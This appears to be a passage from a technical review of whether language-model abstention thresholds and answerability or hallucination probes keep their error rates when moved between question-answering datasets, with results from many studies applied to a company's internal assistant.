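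The calibration was no longer reliable after post-training, or when models reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Training to predict text penalises a model for giving an answer too much or too little probability. The model can correct these errors if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. When it reasons step by step, it often can't make that prediction until it has worked through the problem.

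Their theory also assumes that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the model's training text. That is plausible for trivia, but the company's manuals and contracts are unpublished, so 70% agreement may not mean 70% accuracy on questions about them, even with a base model and short answers.

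## What happened when thresholds were moved between question-answering datasets?

To test proxy calibration directly, researchers set a threshold with labels from one dataset, then measure coverage and errors on another without changing the threshold. The second dataset needs labels only for that measurement. Few researchers have run such tests on question answering. The two most informative tests, both from autumn 2026, used open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and short factual questions without documents. Every question had an answer, so all the models' mistakes were wrong answers to answerable questions.

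The tests used three public datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open. PopQA's questions cover subjects that range from famous to obscure. NQ-Open contains the search queries from Natural Questions without the Wikipedia paragraphs, so a model has to answer from memory.

### From TriviaQA to PopQA and back

Moon tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. Each checkpoint first answered all the questions with an instruction never to abstain. Moon then measured P(True) for each answer in a new chat.

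Moon took 500 labelled questions from one dataset and fitted an increasing function that turns P(True) into an estimated probability that the answer is right. On 250 questions from the other dataset, the system answered only if this estimate exceeded $t$. The table shows the average utility, which is coverage × (accuracy − $t$), so never answering scores 0. For comparison, the last row uses labels from the same mix of questions as the test.

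| Labels from | Tested on | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | −0.011 | −0.066 | −0.002 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | +0.142 | +0.015 | +0.002 |
| Both | Both | +0.092 | +0.012 | +0.001 |

With TriviaQA labels and $t = 0.75$, the checkpoints answered 29% of the PopQA questions on average. Their utility of −0.066 implies that about 52% of those answers were right, since 0.29 × (0.522 − 0.75) ≈ −0.066. The rule should have let through only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right.

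In the other direction, the threshold set with PopQA labels was too cautious on TriviaQA. At $t = 0.75$, the checkpoints answered only 11% of the questions, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 89%. They could have answered many more and still had a net gain.

The fitted function never changes the order of the answers, so the choice of source affects only where the cutoff on P(True) falls. These results suggest that the same P(True) meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. With invented numbers, the situation might look like this:

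| P(True) | Right on TriviaQA | Right on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 75% |

At $t = 0.75$, the cutoff tuned on TriviaQA labels is 0.90. Using it on PopQA lets through answers scored between 0.90 and 0.98, which are right only 50% to 75% of the time and lose points on average. The cutoff tuned on PopQA labels is 0.98. On TriviaQA, every answer scored above 0.98 is at least 90% likely to be right, so these answers gain points on average, but the system misses the gains from answers scored between 0.90 and 0.98.

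A cutoff that is too strict can therefore discard good answers but, unlike one that is too lenient, it can't push the expected utility below zero as long as every answer above it has more than a $t$ chance of being right. Strictness also does less harm at $t = 0.5$, where a right answer adds more utility and many TriviaQA answers apparently clear even an overly strict cutoff.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the TriviaQA threshold's failure at 0.75. On PopQA, the threshold scored 0.071 lower (95% interval 0.033 to 0.091) than a prompt that told the model to answer or reply "I abstain". It was clearly worse than this prompt for six of the 12 checkpoints and clearly better for none. Moon points out that the two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and subject popularity, so the test can't show which of these caused the problem.

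Using labels from another dataset still did better than using no labels. At $t = 0.75$, the average utility over Moon's two transfers was about −0.03, compared with about −0.10 from treating the raw P(True) as a probability.

### Borrowing from a harder dataset

After seeing Moon's results, a developer might tune the threshold on the hardest benchmark available. This should reduce the risk of showing too many wrong answers, but the system may then answer very few questions.

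*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds on datasets other than the ones they were set on, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, its method accepts a threshold only if an upper bound on the error rate stays within a limit. With thresholds set on Natural Questions, the system answered none of the TriviaQA questions. With thresholds set on MMLU, two of the three models answered none of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions.

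The method abstains on everything if no threshold on the source dataset meets the limit. That may have happened here, because there is no threshold to carry over if the model makes many mistakes on the source even at high confidence. The model could still be good at the target task.

Salem and colleagues also found that when they changed the mix of question groups between calibration and testing, a single threshold exceeded the error limit within groups in up to 47% of trials.

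The company also can't tell whether a benchmark is harder for its model than employees' questions are without marking some answers.

### From TriviaQA to NQ-Open

Terven and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They used 500 labelled TriviaQA questions to convert P(True) into a probability, then applied the same conversion to 500 questions from NQ-Open. They did the same with the score from their answer checker, a version of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to TriviaQA questions. They computed both scores for the same draft answers. The checker's results are averages over three training runs.

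| Score | $t$ | Tested on | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.65 | TriviaQA | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.048 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | NQ-Open | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 |
| Answer checker | 0.65 | TriviaQA | 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| Answer checker | 0.65 | NQ-Open | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| Answer checker | 0.85 | TriviaQA | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| Answer checker | 0.85 | NQ-Open | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

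The second row matches the utility formula, since 0.212 × (0.368 − 0.65) ≈ −0.060. The system answered 106 of the 500 questions, 39 correctly and 67 incorrectly. Each right answer earned 0.35 points and each wrong one lost 0.65, for a net loss of about 30 points.

P(True) did respond to the change of dataset. Fewer drafts got high scores, so coverage fell by almost half, from 40.2% to 21.2%. But the drop was too small to make up for the model's lower accuracy. The table leaves out P(True) at $t = 0.85$ because the system gave only two answers on TriviaQA and one on NQ-Open at that threshold, too few to judge it.

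As in Moon's test, using labels from another dataset was better than using none. Raw P(True) had an average utility of −0.229 on NQ-Open over the two values of $t$. Recalibrating it on TriviaQA raised this average to −0.031, mainly by making the system answer far fewer questions.

### Better ranking without a usable threshold

On NQ-Open, the answer checker ranked answers much better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. The checker's AUROC was also slightly higher than the 0.779 that P(True) had reached on TriviaQA, where the same procedure produced a positive utility. But the checker's average utility on NQ-Open was −0.012, still worse than never answering.

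One reason is that the checker's probabilities were too high for NQ-Open. Only 54% of the answers it rated above 0.65 were right. Of those it rated above 0.85, 66% were right, compared with 89% on TriviaQA.

Raising the threshold would not have helped much. Suppose answering breaks even at an accuracy of $t = 0.65$, but the developers use the stricter cutoff of 0.85. The system then answers only 4.3% of NQ-Open questions and gets 66.2% of those right. Its utility is 0.043 × (0.662 − 0.65), or about 0.0005, which is roughly break-even. A still higher cutoff might have done better, but the developers would have needed NQ-Open labels to find it.

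The system's answers were also right less often on NQ-Open. When filtered by raw P(True), it answered about half of the NQ-Open questions and got 70% of those wrong, compared with 36% on TriviaQA. When right answers are rare, many wrong answers can score above the cutoff even if the score has a good AUROC.

### How much of the failure is a grading problem?

Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact match, which rejects correct answers that use different words. To find out how much this mattered, they reviewed 150 responses, half from each dataset. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response and one person checked it.

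The reviewer judged as right 40 responses that exact matching had marked wrong, including 19 on NQ-Open. All 64 responses that exact matching had marked right stayed right. After these corrections, the checker's average utility on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006. P(True) remained lower, at about −0.019.

The interval includes zero, so the checker could be better or worse than never answering on NQ-Open. The review covered only a small part of the data, and its corrections to the grades of right and wrong answers all went in the same direction, so a full review would probably raise the utility further. Better labels for the TriviaQA training and calibration answers could also change the scores themselves, which the review didn't test.

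Kamath and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined 100 of their system's most confident errors on TriviaQA. In 62 of them, the system had given a valid alternative answer or had picked out slightly different words from the passage. If graders wrongly reject answers more often on one dataset than on another, a good threshold will seem to have failed to transfer.

### Domains with very different error rates

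In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) moved thresholds between three domains, using six methods of detecting false answers and four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For each domain, Cherif chose the thresholds with the best F1 for detecting false answers, then applied them to all three. The table shows the average F1 over the six methods. The last row shows the F1 from flagging every answer as false, calculated from the share of false answers.

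| Threshold from | ARC (2.5% false) | Natural Questions (74% false) | TruthfulQA (93% false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

If a share $\pi$ of the answers is false, flagging every answer gives a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so the F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. If 74% are false, for example, the F1 is 1.48/1.74, or 0.85.

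The rows for Natural Questions and TruthfulQA are identical and close to the last row, which shows the result of flagging every answer. Their thresholds probably flagged most answers in every domain. They can't have flagged all answers, or the figures would match the last row exactly. On two of the three domains, flagging everything would have worked better than the tuned thresholds. This is strange for thresholds chosen to maximise F1, and suggests that the search didn't include a cutoff low enough to flag everything.

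On ARC, 195 of the 200 answers were right. If a detector catches all five wrong answers and has an F1 of 0.06, it must flag about 160 of the 200. An assistant that used it to decide when to abstain would withhold most of its correct answers.

This experiment is weak evidence about how well thresholds transfer in general. Each domain had only 50 questions, and ARC's results depend on five false answers. Cherif also reversed three of the six scores because they tended to rank right answers as more suspicious than false ones, and that correction requires labels. The experiment illustrates what happens when error rates differ greatly between source and target, but the differences in F1 come mostly from those error rates.

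### Adding a second source dataset

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues tested whether labels from several datasets would help their SQuAD-trained BERT system handle an unfamiliar dataset. They predicted BERT's mistakes with a classifier that used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities.

Kamath and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus one of five other datasets. They tested both on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from a dataset that neither version had seen, and averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the additional dataset and the unseen one.

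| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The second dataset helped even though it was different from the test dataset, and it helped most when the two were similar. For instance, TriviaQA and SearchQA both use text from web pages, and each helped when the other was the test dataset. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining several facts. The classifier's advantage over answer probability almost disappeared when all the test questions came from the same source.

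Kamath and colleagues used the test questions' labels to find the highest coverage at each accuracy level. These coverage figures therefore measure how well each score ranks the answers, not how a borrowed threshold would have performed. A developer without target labels wouldn't know which threshold achieves them.

The effect of a borrowed threshold can be estimated from their other results. BERT's accuracy on SQuAD was 81%, so a developer who wanted the highest coverage at 80% accuracy there would have let it answer every question, whichever score they used. BERT's average accuracy on the other five datasets was 39%, so if half the questions came from SQuAD and half from those datasets, its accuracy would have been about 60%, and about 40% of its answers would have been wrong instead of the 20% the developer expected.

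Recent work also often measures ranking alone. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust thresholds on each test set so that all the methods they compare answer the same share of questions. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test a threshold from one dataset on another. Their results show how much error rates can differ between datasets. When Qwen3-8B answered the 47% of Natural Questions with the best scores, 39% of its answers were wrong. With the same type of score, it answered 60% of TriviaQA questions and got only 9% of those wrong.

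### Transfers that worked

Some thresholds have kept their error rates on new material, mostly when the source and the target had a lot in common.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, present a system that splits a long factual response into separate claims and makes a claim vaguer if the model's confidence in it is below a threshold. They set thresholds for several target error rates on LongFact and used them on FactScore. On average across models, the error rates stayed roughly in line with the targets. Both datasets ask for long factual text, and the same program checked the claims against Wikipedia, so the confidence scores and correctness labels had similar meanings in both. This average can still hide thresholds that were too strict for one model and too lenient for another.

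Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, moved thresholds between datasets and between scoring methods. Thresholds did substantially worse when moved to a different scoring method than when moved only to a different dataset. A company that switches from P(True) to agreement between samples should therefore set a new threshold, even if nothing else changes.

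In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered 300 questions about videos after receiving either 18 or 6 frames. The researchers set a threshold for a 10% error rate with 18 frames. The same threshold produced an error rate of 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The threshold worked because the model's confidence fell when it had less evidence. But the test changed only the amount of evidence, so it gives little indication of how a threshold would perform on a different kind of question.

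Davidov and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model will solve a maths problem, then tested how well it transferred between school and olympiad problems. The probe trained on school problems did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse. They compared accuracy at equal abstention rates, so the result shows that the probe's ranking carried over but doesn't show whether a threshold would keep its error rate.

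Similar difficulty may matter more than similar subject matter when a threshold is moved between datasets. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports results for methods that estimate GPT-4o's chance of success, fitted on one dataset and used on another. Between MATH500, a set of maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the average gap between estimated and actual success was about 0.07 in both directions. Between Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions, and MMLU-Pro, it was 0.71 in one direction and 0.45 in the other. The researchers didn't apply a threshold, but with gaps that large, a cutoff of 0.75 would correspond poorly to a 75% chance of being right.

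For the company, this would favour a benchmark on which its model is wrong about as often as on employees' questions. A benchmark about corporate travel could be a worse source for the threshold than one about an unrelated subject if the model makes far fewer mistakes on the travel questions.

### Current frontier models

No published study appears to have moved an abstention threshold from one question-answering dataset to another with the most capable current models. Moon's evidence covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the main transfer test used models of at most 8 billion. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which tests hosted models on two question-answering datasets, lists threshold transfer as an unresolved question.

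*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared newer models' confidence with their accuracy on a single benchmark. The average gap was 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Testing whether a threshold would transfer requires at least a second dataset, preferably one on which the model is much less accurate.

Tests outside ordinary question answering suggest caution about reusing a cutoff. Yao and colleagues, working with gpt-6-luna, found that one cutoff could give very different error rates across tasks and languages. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) covers newer models that carry out computer tasks in many steps. The researchers used the early steps to predict whether a model would succeed, and made a prediction only when the score reached 0.95. On SWE-bench,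 a set of programming tasks, this cutoff allowed well over 100 predictions for GPT-5 mini. On TerminalBench, which tests work in a command-line environment, neither this cutoff nor one of 0.90 allowed any predictions of success for the same model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the score was still accurate there.

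## When does detection of unanswerable questions carry over to new data?

The two main transfer tests used only answerable questions, so they don't show whether a detector of unanswerable questions works on a new dataset. In recent experiments, the scores of such detectors often carried over between similar datasets, but a threshold set on one dataset could fail badly even on a similar one.

Most of these experiments use probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The idea that activations contain information about whether a question is answerable comes largely from Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They found strong signs that a model's activations differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the model confidently makes up an answer.

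### Training and freezing a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Kamiński and colleagues ran each question through a model once, without letting it reply, and took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. By that point the model has processed the whole question and any passage that comes with it. They standardised each number $h_i$ using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in the training data, then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$:

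$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

A higher $s$ means the question looks more like the unanswerable ones in the training data. To test transfer, they froze the weights, the constant, the means and the standard deviations, and computed $s$ for every question in another dataset. They used the new dataset's labels only to calculate the AUROC and, in the main experiments, to help choose the layer.

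That exception matters a little because a developer without target labels has to choose the layer using only the source data. When Kamiński and colleagues chose it this way, the average AUROC on other datasets usually fell, for example from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3.6-27B.

### The reason a question has no answer

Kamiński and colleagues tested six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters on six datasets, two for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. The unanswerable questions in SUM and UMWP are maths problems that leave out something needed to solve them. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In SelfAware and KUQ, they are questions nobody knows the answer to. Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable.

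On the dataset they came from, the probes were excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model. The results on other datasets were as follows:

| Trained and tested on | Same reason? | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | Yes | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in either direction | Yes | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, in either direction | No | 0.38–0.94 |
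| Maths and MuSiQue, in either direction | No | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware, then SUM | No | 0.46–0.57 |

Every probe was useful on the other dataset when the questions in both were unanswerable for the same reason, but when the reasons differed, some probes still worked very well and others failed completely. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe ranked the questions almost backwards. The results also depended on the layer. At a layer chosen for the four datasets in the original experiment, AUROC for transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, so the worst results were much better.

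Kamiński and colleagues consider it unproven that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "the passage doesn't say". SelfAware's two classes differ in wording, so a probe can learn cues that are useless on maths problems. After they removed the part of the hidden state that word counts could predict, the AUROC of probes trained on SelfAware and tested on SUM rose to between 0.53 and 0.80. Three of the six models passed 0.65, the limit they had set in advance for poor transfer. They also measured the angles between the directions in activation space that separate the classes. In every model, the direction for unknowable questions was further from the other two than those were from each other, but this difference disappeared in all six after they adjusted for the covariance of the activations.

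Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found similar variation with an older model, Gemma 2. Their probe, trained on 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, was about 90% accurate on that dataset. It also did well on simple equations, some of which contained a variable with no given value, although probes at an earlier layer did considerably worse. It did badly on questions about the age of a celebrity named in a short text. The text never gives the age, so whether the question is answerable depends more on what the model learned about the person in training than on what the text contains.

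Detection can still carry over when the questions in the two datasets are unanswerable for different reasons. Wagner trained probes on SelfAware and tested them on CREPE, where the unanswerable questions rest on a false assumption. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.70 across five models, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for probes trained on CREPE, so training on another dataset lowered it only slightly. But the SelfAware probes did far worse on CREPE than on SelfAware. At an AUROC of 0.67, a probe given one answerable and one unanswerable question ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

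Wagner also tested the smallest model on plain factual questions about real and invented countries, which share no vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical questions. The probe trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.76 on the country questions, and a probe trained on the country questions had an AUROC of 0.64 on SelfAware. Detection therefore partly carries over between very different kinds of unanswerable question, but these figures are a better guide to how well than the near-perfect ones from SelfAware alone.

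Most of the company's unanswerable questions will be about rules that its documents leave out. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue also ask for information missing from the supplied text, so a probe trained on either dataset is a sensible candidate, while one trained on SelfAware is a poor one. Questions with a false premise, such as how to claim a weekend allowance that doesn't exist, need a separate test.

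### How closely the passage matches the question

Questions in two datasets can be unanswerable for the same reason but differ in how hard they are to detect. If an unanswerable question about parental leave comes with a page on forklift maintenance, a model can reject it by noticing that the topics don't match. The company's assistant rarely gets such an easy case, because its search always returns the pages closest to the question. When the answer is missing, the model is likely to receive a page about parental leave that omits the detail the employee wants.

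Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, fine-tuned T5-XL, an early language model, on questions from Natural Questions. They paired some questions with the right passage and others with a random one, for which the correct output was "unanswerable". They then tested the model on two kinds of harder passage written by ChatGPT. One kind discussed the question without giving the answer. For a question about who plays King Joffrey, for instance, the passage praised the actor's performance but never named him. The other kind mentioned the answer in an unrelated context.

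| Training data | Random passage | Passage discusses the question | Passage only mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The figures are abstention rates, and abstaining was always the correct response. The model trained with random passages had apparently learned to detect a change of topic. A developer who tested it only on random passages would have seen it abstain 98% of the time and had no sign of a problem. Adding SQuAD 2.0 to the training data, whose unanswerable questions refer to things the passage does discuss, fixed the problem almost completely.

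This experiment retrained a whole model instead of fitting a probe, and the ChatGPT passages were only a sentence or two long. The table also covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model became too cautious with answerable ones. But the difference between 1.1% and 99.9% is far too large for these details to explain. Zhang and colleagues' probes had a much milder form of the same problem, doing somewhat worse on SQuAD 2.0 after training on empty passages.

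Training on unanswerable questions paired with related passages doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer well. Heindrich and colleagues also trained probes on a version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that makes questions unanswerable by pairing them with the passage from a similar question. These probes transferred considerably worse than those trained on SQuAD 2.0. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that the BoolQ data may be of lower quality, and point out that this method produces only one type of unanswerable question, whereas SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers made questions unanswerable in many ways.

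Passages that give a wrong answer may be the hardest to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates such passages by replacing the correct answer in a text with a plausible alternative, and counts abstaining as the only correct response. Instructions to abstain did not solve the problem for the small models in the study. The company's travel rules from last year are a similar case. A detector of missing answers is unlikely to reject a question about hotel allowances if the page states an allowance, even an outdated one.

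The company can check how close its passages are to the questions without marking any answers. It can take some questions employees have asked, remove the page that best matches each one, and look at what the search returns instead. If those pages are on the same subject as the question, a benchmark that pairs questions with random passages is the wrong source for the cutoff.

### Single questions and conversations

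Employees also ask follow-up questions, but public benchmarks mostly contain single questions. Kamiński and colleagues built a set of 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, the user made 6 trays of muffins, each tray holds 12, the muffins sell for \$2 each, and a quarter of them go to charity. Calculating how much money the sale will raise requires all four facts. Every point in a conversation therefore has a label showing whether the user has given enough information.

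Probes trained on single questions generally transferred poorly to the conversations, even though the task resembles a maths problem with a missing quantity. At the layers where the probes were strongest, their AUROC on the conversations was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated too early that the user had said enough, usually by one or two turns. Some very early layers gave an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, but Kamiński and colleagues attribute part of this to surface features of the text.

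Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, but a simple measure of how far along the conversation was did equally well, because later turns are more likely to be complete. Among turns at the same position, the probe and a classifier that only counted the user's words both had an AUROC of about 0.8.

One cause of the failure may be the model's own earlier replies, which it processes again at each turn. For Granite, removing them raised the best AUROC of the single-question probe from 0.79 to 0.83. So a probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 might suit the first question an employee asks, but the evidence doesn't support using it on follow-up questions such as "And what about contractors?"

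### Detectors of unsupported answers

Some probes are meant to detect hallucinations, which here means answers that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. Such a probe would appeal to the company because it might catch wrong answers to answerable questions, which answerability probes mostly miss, as well as answers to unanswerable questions.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) first examined why such detectors did well on RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which people marked the hallucinations. The responses answer questions, summarise news or describe businesses from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing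 else had an AUROC of 0.71. The published detectors in the comparison had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75, so most of their apparent ability to detect hallucinations could have come from identifying the task.

They then moved detectors between RAGTruth and SQuAD. For Llama 2 7B, a linear probe had these results:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.69 |
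| RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.51 |
| SQuAD | RAGTruth | 0.45 |

Using only the question-answering part of RAGTruth as the source didn't help, although SQuAD is also a question-answering dataset with short passages. The more elaborate detectors were close to chance too. When the AUROC is 0.5, no threshold does better than guessing, so even a large set of target labels couldn't make these scores useful.

Dubanowska and colleagues say that some of these detectors may work for particular pairs of datasets or for a narrower definition of hallucination. The maths probe of Davidov and colleagues is an example, as it carried over well between school and olympiad problems. Problems in both sets have a definite answer, and the probe had to predict only a single, well-defined event.

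A change of writing style alone can weaken a probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On questions in three other styles, the AUROC was 0.095 lower on average, and it fell most on questions written like notes. The questions employees type into a chat box also differ in style from benchmark questions.

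### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC figures for answerability probes do not measure whether a threshold chosen on the source data works on the target data. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by building a gate, a rule that replaces the model's reply with an abstention whenever the probe classifies a question as unanswerable. They used four datasets (SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware) and left out one reason for unanswerability at a time, so the probe tested on SQuAD 2.0 was trained only on maths problems and SelfAware.

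To turn the score $s$ into a probability, they used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $A$ and $B$ to labelled examples:

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}.$$

The gate abstained when this probability was above 0.5. This cutoff is still borrowed from the source datasets, even though 0.5 looks like a natural choice that needs no tuning. The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when $s$ exceeds $-B/A$ (for a positive $A$), and both $A$ and $B$ came from held-out questions in those datasets.

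A response counted as correct if the system abstained on an unanswerable question or answered an answerable one correctly. Half the questions were unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would score 50%. The table shows results for two of the models at different cutoffs. When the gate didn't act, the model gave its ordinary reply, which was sometimes a refusal, and the table includes those refusals.

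| Cutoff | Qwen: unanswerable withheld | Qwen: answerable withheld | Qwen: correct | Granite: unanswerable withheld | Granite: answerable withheld | Granite: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 73% | 57.5% | 84% | 73% | 54.8% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 68% | 58.2% | 80% | 66% | 54.9% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 64% | 58.9% | 73% | 59% | 52.6% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 59% | 60.0% | 60% | 45% | 49.2% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 48% | 60.3% | 38% | 24% | 44.1% |

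At a cutoff of 0.5, Qwen with the gate withheld 86% of the answers it should have withheld, but also 64% of those it should have given. This was still clearly better than the model alone, which was correct only 37.8% of the time because it answered far too many unanswerable questions. But adding one line to the prompt telling the model to abstain when it couldn't answer made Qwen correct 63.6% of the time and Granite 61.1%. No cutoff in the table matches either figure, and Granite's best result is only five points above never answering.

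The best cutoff was also above 0.5 for Qwen (0.9) and below it for Granite (about 0.3), although both gates came from the same procedure and datasets.

The gate did poorly because, with the cutoff at 0.5, it acted on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Raising the cutoff would let more maths answers through but do nothing for SQuAD 2.0, while lowering it would catch some SQuAD 2.0 questions but block even more maths answers. The scores for SQuAD 2.0 were still informative, even though they all fell below the cutoff. For Granite, a probe that had never seen SQuAD 2.0 ranked its questions with an AUROC of 0.90 at the best layer, though this figure is optimistic because the layer was chosen using SQuAD 2.0's labels.

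In this test, questions in the source and target datasets were always unanswerable for different reasons. Lavi and colleagues tested thresholds between datasets that share the same reason. They used SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, which all pair each question with a passage, and a question is unanswerable when its passage doesn't contain the answer.

Their detector is simpler than a logistic regression. They subtract the average hidden state of the answerable questions from that of the unanswerable ones to get a direction $v$. The score of a new question with hidden state $h$ is its projection onto that direction, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. To choose among layers and token positions, they add each candidate direction to the model's hidden states and keep the one that most increases the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable". Adding enough of the chosen direction made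 the models abstain on about 96% of all questions, including those with answers.

The table shows how a direction from SQuAD 2.0 performed with Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions the detector let through, followed by the share of unanswerable questions it caught.

| Tested on | Direction and threshold from SQuAD 2.0 | Direction from SQuAD 2.0, threshold from target | Direction and threshold from target |
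|---|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 92.9% / 90.5% | 90.9% / 92.0% | 96.7% / 96.1% |
| Natural Questions | 67.1% / 84.7% | 76.1% / 78.7% | 77.3% / 80.0% |
| MuSiQue | 16.4% / 97.9% | 77.2% / 76.7% | 76.5% / 77.8% |

The reused threshold worked well on RepLiQA and tolerably on Natural Questions. On MuSiQue, it would have withheld five out of six answers that the passages supported. MuSiQue's questions require several facts, so they may score as less answerable even when the passages contain all of them. With a threshold set on labelled MuSiQue questions, the SQuAD 2.0 direction did as well as MuSiQue's own, which shows that the ranking carried over completely and the reused threshold caused the whole failure.

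The error reversed when a direction and threshold from MuSiQue were used on SQuAD 2.0. They let through 99.6% of the answerable questions but caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable ones. Resetting the threshold raised the share of unanswerable questions caught to 78.1% and lowered the share of answerable questions let through to 87.0%.

Lavi and colleagues also report that their detector's catch rate for unanswerable questions was only about 7 percentage points lower on unfamiliar datasets than on its own, compared with a 30-point drop for a logistic regression. But a bad threshold can still have a high catch rate, as the threshold with the highest rate in the table, 97.9%, rejected nearly everything.

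Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors by hand and attributed only 53 to the detector. Many of the others came from wrong labels in the benchmarks, mostly in Natural Questions. One question asked where in the body the ileum is. The passage described it as the last part of the small intestine, yet the dataset listed the question as unanswerable. These wrong labels may partly explain why even a direction and threshold from Natural Questions did no better than 80% on that dataset.

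The same directions also worked to some extent on questions that come without a passage. With thresholds set on the new data, they reached F1 scores of 71% to 79% on SelfAware and 59% to 62% on CREPE. With thresholds carried over from other data, the scores were 46% to 57% on SelfAware and 36% to 46% on CREPE.

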